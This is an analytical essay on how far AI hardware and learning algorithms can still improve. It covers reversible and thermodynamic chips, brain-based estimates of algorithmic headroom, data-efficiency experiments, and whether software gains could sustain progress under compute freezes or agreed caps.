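The main obstacle to reversible chips is speed. In an ideal adiabatic circuit, taking twice as long roughly halves the energy lost, but the operator then needs twice as many chips to do the same work in the same time. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 costs $30,000 and uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. At those prices, running reversible chips at half speed would save about $1,500 on electricity but require another $30,000 of hardware. Reversible computing therefore makes economic sense only if chips become much cheaper relative to power, or if power is so scarce that operators can't buy more at any price.

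### Thermodynamic computing

Thermodynamic chips use thermal noise instead of suppressing it. Extropic, an American start-up, builds circuits called pbits that flip randomly between 0 and 1 with adjustable probabilities. *From One to One Billion* (2026) describes the company's Z1 chip, which uses less than one watt and has 269,568 pbits, each connected to 16 neighbours. Extropic plans early access in 2027 and claims up to 10,000 times the energy efficiency of GPUs for suitable workloads.

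The specifications suggest a smaller advantage in basic operations. If every pbit updates 50 million times a second, each update uses at most 74 femtojoules. An update combines signals from 16 neighbours, which is equivalent to about 32 ordinary operations. Each operation therefore uses at most 2.3 femtojoules, roughly a thirtieth of the energy Rubin uses at 4 bits. A larger gain would have to come from tasks in which random sampling replaces many more digital steps. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* reports that the 10,000× result came from simulations and one tested random-number circuit.

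The main overhead here is in the algorithms, because today's language models consist mostly of matrix multiplication and developers would have to redesign them around sampling. The Z1 also has only about 216,000 adjustable connections, while leading models have trillions of parameters.

### How many years of progress remain?

The table shows how many years of steady progress from Rubin it would take to reach each ceiling, at the long-run rate of 1.4× a year and at a slower 1.2×, the low end of the recent 4-bit gains. The Landauer rows assume ten erasures per 8-bit operation.

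| Ceiling | Gain over Rubin | Years at 1.4× | Years at 1.2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS, low estimate | 60× | 12 | 22 |
| CMOS, central estimate | 310× | 17 | 31 |
| CMOS, high estimate | 1,500× | 22 | 40 |
| Landauer, with one error a day | 50,000× | 32 | 59 |
| Landauer, absolute minimum | 4 million× | 45 | 83 |

Progress would probably slow well before reaching a ceiling, so these dates are, if anything, too early. Over the next five years, the two rates give a gain of only 2.5× to 5.4×, far below even the low CMOS estimate, so the pace of engineering matters much more than the laws of physics over that period.

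New technologies also have to beat conventional chips that keep improving. Ice River's measured gain of 1.41× equals about one year of ordinary progress at the long-run rate. Extropic's 10,000× would equal 27 years, but nobody has shown it on a large AI model. Vaire hopes to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. A new technology that arrives in 2030 will compete with conventional chips two to four times as efficient as Rubin.

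## How far are learning algorithms from the best possible?

The Landauer limit sets the minimum energy a chip needs to erase a bit, but nobody has derived a similar minimum for the computation needed to learn a given capability. Estimates of how much better learning algorithms could get therefore rely on comparisons, mostly with the human brain. They range from almost no improvement to a factor of a trillion or more.

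The minimum computation needed for learning is hard to establish, partly because proving that no faster method exists requires ruling out every possible faster program, which computer scientists can do for very few problems. The problem itself is also hard to define. A program that already contained a trained model's parameters could "train" that model by writing them out, at about one operation per parameter. A useful definition of the minimum therefore has to specify what the learner knows at the start.

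Theory gives a clearer limit on how well a learner can use data than on how little compute it needs. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction, considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computable predictor can beat it by more than a fixed total, however much data arrives. But running it would take infinite compute, so it shows how much a learner could get out of its data but not how much compute that requires.

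### Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude

In its note on physical limits, Forethought estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The argument has four steps:

1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. GPT-6 would take about 10²⁹ FLOP if the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 matched the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
3. If GPT-6 were as useful per FLOP as a brain, it would have needed 100,000 times as much compute to learn as a person does. That suggests at least 5 OOMs of headroom.
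4. The brain isn't the limit either. Better data and better-than-brain algorithms add 4 to 10 OOMs, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12.

A gain of 12 OOMs at a fixed level of capability is hard to believe. It would reduce 10²⁹ FLOP to 10¹⁷, which a single H100 at 40% utilisation could do in about four minutes. With that much compute, a model with 10 billion parameters, trained in the usual way, would train on about 1.7 million tokens, or roughly a dozen novels. This text could convey about 30 million bits, at a maximum of 17 bits per token, while a model with 100 billion parameters can store some 200 billion bits of facts. A gain that large could apply only to skills, or to very large runs that use methods that help more as compute grows.

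### What GPT-6 really took

The second step has already proved wrong as a forecast. OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each full GPT generation, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Continuing that trend would have required 10²⁷ FLOP to pretrain GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because better post-training had reduced the need for pretraining.

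GPT-6 can't have used anything close to 10²⁹ FLOP. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected the largest site to manage more than 40 such runs a month by the end of 2026. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so that site could do roughly 10²⁷ FLOP a month and would need about eight years to reach 10²⁹. Even the largest site Lee expected by the end of 2027 would need 22 months. A three-month run in 2026 could have reached perhaps 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Lower precision or several linked sites might have raised that a few-fold, but not the 30-fold needed to reach 10²⁹.

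Other frontier models used much less compute. Most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the claim only covers "most" models.

With these figures, the gap to a human lifetime is about 3.5 OOMs for the largest plausible run and less than 2 for most Claude models, compared with Forethought's 5. If Forethought's other additions stay the same, the midpoint drops from 12 OOMs to between 9 and 10.5. Part of the difference is headroom that developers have used up since Forethought wrote in March 2025.

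### How much does a brain compute?

The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 30 years. The rate is very uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, multiplied the number of signals crossing synapses each second (10¹³ to 10¹⁵) by 1 to 100 FLOP per signal to get 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

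| Brain's computation | Thirty years of learning | Gap to a 10²⁹ FLOP run | Gap to a 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² FLOP | 7 OOMs | 4 OOMs |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 OOMs | 2 OOMs |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 OOMs | None |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 10³⁰ FLOP | None | None |

Even within Carlsmith's main range, the brain could be anywhere from no more efficient at learning than a 2026 model to 10,000 times as efficient.

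A lifetime's computation also leaves out evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to produce the layout, instincts and learning rules in a newborn's brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes. That is far too little for a full set of trained weights, which takes up 200 gigabytes in a model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters. Evolution's contribution therefore looks more like designing an architecture than training, and estimates of training compute leave out design work for AI models too. Leaving out both makes the comparison fairer, but it gives no reason to think that researchers can find the brain's learning rules easily.

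A bigger problem with the comparison is that models learn about far more subjects than any one person. Someone who read for eight hours a day for 30 years would read about 1.3 billion words. The example model from earlier trains on 15 trillion tokens, over 8,000 times as much text, and learns something about nearly every field and dozens of languages. If matching that took the combined learning of 1,000 specialists, the human total would rise to 10²⁷ FLOP, and most of the models above would already be more efficient than people. But specialists share most of their basic knowledge, so adding up their whole lifetimes overstates how much learning that breadth requires.

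There is also no single human level for a model to reach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, which almost no person could match. But people still learn many physical skills, such as driving, with far less practice than machines need.

### Going beyond the brain

The last 4 to 10 OOMs come from an earlier analysis by Davidson and Houlden. Forethought gives several reasons for this estimate. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and their learning material could be much better. Brains have to fit biological constraints, and people have to coordinate through language. Some people learn much faster than others, and evolution, a blind search, is unlikely to have found the best design.

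All of this is plausible, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the total gain. The sizes of the individual gains are mostly guesses by people with relevant expertise, and some could be far too low or too high. Adding them up also assumes that they are independent, which the component-swapping experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give reason to doubt.

Forethought also calls the brain severely undertrained. This claim seems to be based on the rule that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses and 10⁹ seconds of experience, so at one data point per second it gets one data point per 100,000 synapses. Under the rule, it should be far smaller and learn for far longer. But researchers fitted the rule to Transformers, and the brain may follow a different one, since it learns so well from so little data.

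### The case for little headroom

A sceptic can define progress more strictly, as a reduction in the fewest FLOP needed to reach a target loss with an almost unlimited supply of natural text. Finding that minimum means adjusting everything, including the model's size, shape and sparsity and the number of training tokens. Repeating this for several target losses, with an old design and a new one, gives two curves of minimum FLOP against loss that can be compared.

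By this standard, dense Transformers seem to have become only about 6× more efficient since GPT-3. Before Hoffmann and colleagues' work in 2022, nobody was solving this optimisation problem properly. Researchers often had too little data or stopped training too early. Much of the measured progress came from correcting those mistakes, and a developer can correct each of them only once. Byrnes similarly estimates that core algorithms, excluding the Transformer, have improved by less than 10× since 2018.

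Still, the definition excludes some of the most promising gains, including those from better data, which can matter enormously. Chess and Go models with 50 million parameters can match good human players because they learn from the right examples, and reinforcement learning is partly a way of generating such examples. Mixture of experts has added perhaps another 7× on top of the 6×. Slow progress within one family of designs is also weak evidence about others, since the switch from LSTMs to Transformers changed the slope of the curve. There is a strong case that further tuning of Transformers on web text won't bring large gains, but a much weaker case against gains from other sources.

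### How low can loss go?

The loss floor might seem to offer a more objective measure of headroom, but nobody knows where it is. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimated it in a new way. They fitted curves of loss against the amount of training text for three training recipes and got floors between 1.89 and 1.96. If all three recipes approach the entropy of text, the floors should agree, and they roughly do. However, each curve has three free constants and only four data points, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. For two of the recipes, the points are themselves extrapolations to infinitely large models. (The floor isn't comparable with the 1.82 from earlier, because the text is different.)

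Even if we knew the floor exactly, we wouldn't know how much closing the remaining gap would matter. By the corrected loss formula, 12 more OOMs of effective compute would cut the example model's reducible loss from 0.10 to less than 0.001. That reduction is smaller than the current uncertainty about the floor, but it could still matter a great deal, because the hardest predictions, such as the key step of a proof, are rare and barely affect an average over all tokens.

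### Learning more from the same text

Data efficiency is the factor by which a method cuts the text needed to reach a given loss. Kim and colleagues studied it because each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while pretraining compute grows 4×. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens but set no limit on compute.

Repeating the training text or enlarging the model soon raised the loss, because the model began to memorise the text. The lowest loss reached this way was 3.75. Much stronger weight decay, which keeps pulling parameters towards zero, solved this problem, and the best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as model size increased, towards an estimated 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

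Ensembles, which average the outputs of several models trained from different random starting points, did better still. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models was 3.75× as data-efficient as the standard recipe. The headline figure of 5.17× is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. A single 300-million-parameter model that learned from an ensemble of eight models of the same size kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement while taking less compute to run.

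In a test on mathematical text, the researchers reported an even larger gain of 17.5×, because eight models that continued training on 4 billion tokens beat one trained on 73 billion. But nearly 40% of the improvement over the default 4-billion-token run came from a smaller batch size. The 73-billion-token run kept the original settings, so tuning it too would shrink the gain.

The NanoGPT Slowrun is a contest based on the same idea. Unlike the speedrun, it fixes the training text at 100 million tokens, sets no limit on compute and rewards the lowest loss. Within a few weeks, an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, according to Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026).

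In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) found a way to build an ensemble with less compute. They repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate during a single run and save a copy of the model at each low point. Each new copy learns from both the text and the previous copy's predictions. They then use a small held-out sample to set each copy's weight. When copies don't learn from the previous copy's predictions, loss rises from 3.003 to 3.028, which cuts data efficiency from about 12× to 10.8×.

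These multiples depend heavily on the reference model, which does badly with little text. At 100 million tokens, its loss is 4.73. The 1.8-billion-parameter model used for *q0* reaches 3.80 after a single pass over the same amount of text, a 2.3× gain on the contest's scale. Four ordinary passes lower its loss to 3.365, a gain of about 4×. The best result, 12.9×, is therefore only about 3.2× the gain from simple repetition, close to the 3.75× that Kim and colleagues measured.

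### What the saved data costs in compute

Repeated text is nearly as good as fresh text for up to about four passes, so saving data takes little extra compute. Beyond that, it takes much more. The last column below roughly estimates each method's training compute, relative to a model of the same size that reaches the same loss on fresh text. The estimate includes the compute *q0* uses to run ten of the model's 30 layers five times per forward pass, and the compute used by the copy that acts as teacher.

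| Method | Passes over the text | Data efficiency | Training compute against fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 256 | 10× | About 40× |
| *q0* | 256 | 12× | About 65× |
| *q0*, scaled up | 960 | 12.9× | About 230× |

The last step multiplies the compute by almost four and raises data efficiency by less than 10%. Running the models also takes more compute. The best 256-pass version combines 128 copies for every token, although 16 copies do almost as well.

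Among methods for scarce text, *q0* improves compute efficiency. It matches the eight separate models after 56 passes instead of 256, which Mandal and colleagues count as a 4.6× saving. Each pass takes more arithmetic, so the saving in FLOP is probably closer to 2.6×. A developer with plenty of text would still do better to train on fresh text.

Training on machine-written text involves the same trade. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), an existing 8-billion-parameter model rewrote each document in a 200-million-token collection 32 times. Mixing these versions into training gave a data efficiency of 1.48×. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting machine-written reasoning between them gave 1.80×. Writing the 32 versions took about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly ten times as much as training the 300-million-parameter model on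 the original text. The 8-billion-parameter model had also been trained on trillions of other tokens, so the smaller model was learning indirectly from more than the 200 million.

The benefit of synthetic text seems to last through fine-tuning. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained partly on synthetic text scored 4.1 percentage points higher than one trained on repeated text, and still led by 3.7 points after fine-tuning.

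All of these experiments are tiny by frontier standards. Kim and colleagues found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion training tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the text used to train a frontier model.

### Evidence of a near or distant ceiling

The best sign that learning algorithms are near a ceiling would be if several unrelated designs, each tuned as thoroughly as Transformers have been, all ended up on nearly the same curve of loss against compute. That curve would probably reflect the difficulty of the problem more than any one design. Shrinking gains would also suggest a ceiling is near, provided research effort didn't shrink too.

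Finding a design whose loss falls faster with compute would suggest that current algorithms are far from the best possible. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a Transformer's reducible loss fell as C^(−0.093), where C is training compute. If another design's loss fell as C^(−0.12), its efficiency advantage would grow as C^0.29, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. If the two were equally efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP, the new design would be over 50 times as efficient at 10²⁶. Researchers could detect the difference in slope with fairly small training runs, but only if they compared the designs at several sizes instead of picking the better one at a single size.

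Training a model to match the Claude models of 2026 with 10²⁴ FLOP, without a larger teacher model or text generated by one, would demonstrate about two orders of magnitude of headroom more directly. The equivalent for data would be a model that learned language as well as a teenager from 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by early adolescence. The best Slowrun result does about as well as a small model trained on 1.3 billion tokens, which is still far short of a teenager's command of language.

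## Could efficiency sustain progress if compute stopped growing?

If software kept improving at its present rate, efficiency gains alone could sustain between a fifth and three fifths of the current pace of AI progress. But that rate might fall, because researchers need computing power to test new methods, and some of the best methods help only in larger training runs. The answer also depends on what exactly stops growing.

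### What could stall

Spending on training could level off before compute does. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, while the cost has grown 3.5× a year. Better chips account for most of the difference. If spending stopped growing, the 1.49× yearly improvement in performance per dollar would still let training runs grow by about half each year, and developers would also still benefit from all gains in software and precision.

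A limit on electricity would still allow a similar amount of growth, because operators could replace old chips with more efficient ones. Chip efficiency improves by about 1.4× a year. Replacing working chips is expensive, so actual growth would probably be lower.

The effect of a stall in chip supply depends on whether sales stop growing or stop entirely. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5× a year, so the chips now in use amount to only about 13 months of sales at the current rate. If sales stayed at that rate, the world's stock of AI computing power would still almost double in the next year and grow more than fivefold in five years, before counting retired chips. The stock would stop growing only if sales halted. Developers could then still improve software, keep their chips busier and use any lower precision that those chips support, but better utilisation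 and lower precision offer only one-time gains. If effective compute grows 15× a year (5× from compute and 3× from software), doubling utilisation equals about three months of growth.

If text ran short, compute could keep growing but would be less useful. The example model from earlier has about 0.10 of reducible loss. If no more text were available, a larger model could lower that to 0.03 at best, unless developers used methods that let the model learn more from each token.

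The effect of an agreed limit on compute depends on whether it caps training FLOP or the number of chips. Under a FLOP cap, better utilisation and lower precision would not help developers train a stronger model, because they make each operation faster or cheaper without reducing the number of operations. Better algorithms, better data and mixtures of experts would still help. Under a cap on chips, all of these improvements would help.

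### The basic arithmetic

Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as in the formula Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores. If software improves by a factor s each year and training compute by a factor c, then

share of the present pace = ln(c × s) / ln(5 × s)

If compute stops growing (c = 1) and software improves 3× a year, this is ln 3 / ln 15, or 41%. The table covers the range of plausible software rates.

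| What stops growing | Compute growth left | Software at 1.6× | Software at 3× | Software at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.49× a year | 42% | 55% | 69% |
| Power | 1.4× a year | 39% | 53% | 67% |
| All compute | None | 23% | 41% | 59% |

If software accounts for 41% of progress, five years with compute frozen would bring about as much progress as two years do now. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* instead assumes that half of recent progress came from software, which corresponds to software improving 5× a year in this formula.

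Training compute may have grown more slowly than the 5× trend lately, since GPT-5 and most of the Claude models of 2026 seem to have used fairly little of it. If so, software accounts for more of the current pace of progress, and freezing compute would slow progress less.

A stall in data quality alone would slow progress only slightly. In Patel and Han's experiments, model recipes alone improved efficiency by 1.24× a year, compared with 1.57× for recipes and datasets together. If those rates are accurate, freezing the datasets while compute kept growing would reduce the pace of progress by only about 11%. Freezing both datasets and compute would leave about a tenth of that pace. These rates come from small training runs with plenty of text, so they don't cover the case where text runs out.

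### Research needs compute too

All of this arithmetic assumes that software progress would continue unchanged. Whitfill and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that progress depends entirely on compute for experiments. In their model,

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency, and E is the compute available for experiments. The constant λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Software efficiency can grow exponentially as long as experiment compute does. Halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of software efficiency, so the length of tasks that models can complete also grows half as fast.

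Freezing compute would slow progress quickly in this model. Suppose software had been improving 3.5× a year while compute grew 4× a year, and that doubling the experiments doubles the rate of progress (λ = 1). One year into a freeze, software would be improving only 1.7× a year, and after two years only 1.4×. Software would improve about 6.5× over five years, compared with 525× if the old rate had continued. With λ = 0.5, the five-year gain would be about 15×.

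Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to a milder slowdown, using OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. In this scenario, AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. For 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. But progress in the model doesn't depend on research labour, so adding even a million automated researchers wouldn't speed it up.

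Some evidence suggests that important discoveries need large experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which a University of Chicago team found that the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

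Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two good reasons why progress might continue with a fixed supply of compute. First, as algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments at a given level of capability. Second, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of experiments anyone can run near the frontier has fallen over the past ten years, yet software progress apparently hasn't slowed. Researchers may be able to learn enough from small runs. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

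### Methods that pay less at fixed compute

Even if researchers could discover every improvement in small experiments, a compute freeze would reduce the benefit of improvements that work better at larger scale. Forethought illustrates this with the first version of the results from Gundlach and colleagues. Efficiency rose 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 as training compute grew, but it would have risen only 155× at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. The yearly gain would have been 1.9× instead of 3.5×, about half as large on a log scale. Nearly all of the 155× came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, so a developer who already had Transformers would have gained far less.

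If software now improves 3× a year and the same halving applies, it would improve 1.7× a year at fixed compute. Progress would then continue at 20% of its present pace, compared with 41% before the correction.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the correction should be much smaller for the figures that AI companies probably use internally. The argument relies on a made-up example in which a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company measures an efficiency gain of about 3×. Part of that gain exists only because the new methods ran at a larger scale. To remove that part, the company could test the 2026 methods at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP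 to match the resulting model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

The correction is small because Davidson compares each year's methods with the previous year's, so only one year of compute growth inflates the result, whereas Forethought's comparison includes eight years of growth. The size of the correction also depends on how strongly the gains grow with scale. In Davidson's example, tripling the compute raises the measured gain by a third. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew faster, as C^0.39. If every new method behaved the same way, the gain at constant compute would be about 2.2×, which is still well above the result of halving the rate.

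Davidson's argument doesn't necessarily justify the public estimates, many of which compare models over several years. AI companies could settle the question by publishing how well each year's methods perform with the previous year's compute.

Ho is more doubtful that efficiency gains could sustain progress without compute growth. Most models of self-improving AI leave out the possibility that larger training runs produce much of the measured software progress, so they may overestimate how much researchers contribute. Ho also suspects that methods offering huge gains at constant compute are hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them already. Better data may be an exception, because its benefits may depend less on scale.

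Researchers would also have plenty to explore at today's scale if compute stopped growing, because few people have ever had enough compute to look for methods that work only in the largest runs. Forethought suggests that such methods could be more valuable than past ones, so scale dependence could make future progress at constant compute either slower or faster than the historical record implies.

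### Can researchers replace chips?

If AI systems take over AI research, the amount of research labour could grow enormously on the same chips. Whether the extra labour could make up for a shortage of experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Adding labour can keep speeding up research if the elasticity is above 1, but the fixed supply of compute eventually caps the speed if it is below 1.

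*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If total compute is what matters for research, this pattern implies an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that labour and compute replace each other easily.

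The result reverses if progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Those runs have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive, even though compute has become cheaper. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

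Neither estimate is good evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year. In the second estimate, this assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant and puts training compute on both sides of the regression. The first estimate relies on the same rough figures.

Even an elasticity below 1 would allow some acceleration. If labour and compute have equal weight, the most that unlimited labour could speed up research is

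maximum speed-up = 2^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity. A study of US manufacturing found an elasticity of 0.7, which would cap the speed-up at about 5×. Davidson thinks it is probably at least 0.83 in AI research, which would raise the cap to 32× or more. Part of the reason is that manufacturing studies cover small changes in the number of workers, not smarter or faster ones.

### Returns to research

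Faster research doesn't guarantee faster progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measure the returns to research with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on fixed hardware.

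The threshold for that loop is r = 1. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table uses Eth and Davidson's illustrative assumption that the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to improve software 32× |
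|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 4× | 28 years |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2.6 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35× | 10 months |
| 1 | Same | 5 months |
| 2 | 0.71× | 3 months |

So progress can stay fast for a while even when r is below 1. If r were 0.7, software would improve more in the first year than it does in a year now, and then slow down. If r were 0.33, improvement would almost stop after a few doublings.

Researchers have tried to estimate r from the history of several fields. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson added an allowance for post-training and new capabilities to reach a best guess of 1 to 4, then lowered it to 0.5 to 2 to account for fixed hardware. That range is consistent with almost any outcome from a rapid slowdown to explosive progress.

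Ho and Whitfill estimated r separately for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. At OpenAI, compute spending grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. (A continuous rate of 1.1 means tripling every year.) They weighted compute by its share of research spending, about two thirds, so total research effort grew at about 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, so r is 1.1/1.15, or roughly 0.96.

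That figure still attributes to research labour alone progress that also required more compute. If compute is fixed and labour has only a third of the weight, the effective value of r falls to a third of 0.96, or 0.32. Ho's newer guess that software improves 10× a year would raise it to 0.67. It would exceed 1 only if software had been improving more than 30× a year, which is possible but well above most estimates of frontier progress. The calculation assumes that the elasticity is exactly 1 and that spending shares reflect each input's contribution, and both assumptions could easily be wrong.

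The threshold of r = 1 also depends on the assumption that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency produces a 1% gain in research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows for other values by multiplying r by how much AI capabilities rise with algorithmic efficiency and by how much research effort rises with those capabilities. If research effort rose by less than 1%, r would have to exceed 1 by some margin before progress accelerated.

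Training time is another limit. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a similar threshold and finds that once research is very productive, the length of each development cycle limits how fast progress can accelerate. But developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion more than prevent it.

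Despite these arguments, Ho and Davidson give similar odds. Davidson's 2025 note for Forethought gives a 10 to 40% chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude in effective compute within a year without new hardware. Ho gives about a 15% chance of roughly that much software progress, while expecting strong bottlenecks. Both figures are guesses, and under both, such an explosion is possible but not the most likely outcome.

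### The nearest tests

Nobody has seen what happens at the frontier when compute stops growing. METR found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, but the compute was still growing.

Ivanov tested something close to a stall in pretraining by predicting the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of the same 19 open-weight models from their release dates and their base models' losses. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%).

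The share of progress that would survive a general freeze in compute could be more or less than half. The models kept improving at fixed loss partly because developers used more compute for reinforcement learning and longer answers, which a freeze would restrict. But holding loss fixed excludes every improvement in pretraining efficiency, and those would continue to help during a freeze. The sizes of these two effects are unknown.

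Chinese developers are a rougher test, because US export controls have limited their access to advanced chips since 2022. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. Ho considers this unsurprising if software improves severalfold each year, especially with a lot of distillation from stronger models. He cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that distillation doesn't fully explain how Chinese models have caught up.

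Open-weight models, many of the best of them Chinese, have improved about 80% as fast as the frontier as a whole, based on Ivanov's figure of 13.3 points and Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 16.6 for all models. This is limited evidence that efficiency could sustain progress on its own, because these developers' compute was also growing, and they could copy published methods and train on the outputs of leading models. If compute stopped growing worldwide, no developer would be ahead with more compute for the others to learn from.

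The strongest recent sign that large efficiency gains don't require frontier-scale experiments comes from Magic, a small American company. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a training recipe that matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the FLOP, for about $0.5 million. A run ten times as large, costing about $4 million, reached a lower loss than any open-weight base model. Magic has fewer than 100,000 chips and says this left algorithmic efficiency as its only way to compete.

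The size of Magic's advantage varies a lot with the test. It was 15× over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on mathematical reasoning and 127× over DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same text. The FLOP counts exclude any compute used to produce the training data. Because the comparison is with open models, some of the gain may also come from methods that the leading closed companies already use. The result is good evidence that a developer short of chips can find large savings, but weaker evidence that frontier developers could.

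### When the stall is deliberate

Pachocki's proposal to cap perplexity, a measure equivalent to pretraining loss, would deliberately stop progress in pretraining. The proposal accompanied the loss record that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed for METR. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they became better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This would block more efficiency gains than a cap on compute, because developers also couldn't use better pretraining methods to get below the limit. They could still use those methods to reach the permitted loss with less compute, and use the compute they saved for post-training.

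If Ivanov's result carried over to the leading closed models, such a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov considers that large a slowdown far from certain, since developers would probably put much more effort into post-training once pretraining was capped. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a cap but think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

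Larsen and colleagues also warn that unused improvements would pile up. If pretraining methods kept improving 3× a year during a two-year cap, a developer who then broke or left the agreement could immediately train with 9× the effective compute on the same chips. They would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms as well.

Scale dependence also matters for caps on training compute. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. If software improves 3× a year, after five years a run at that limit would be equivalent to one using 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, more than most Claude models of 2026 used. At the slower rate that Forethought calculates for constant compute, it would be equivalent to only about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
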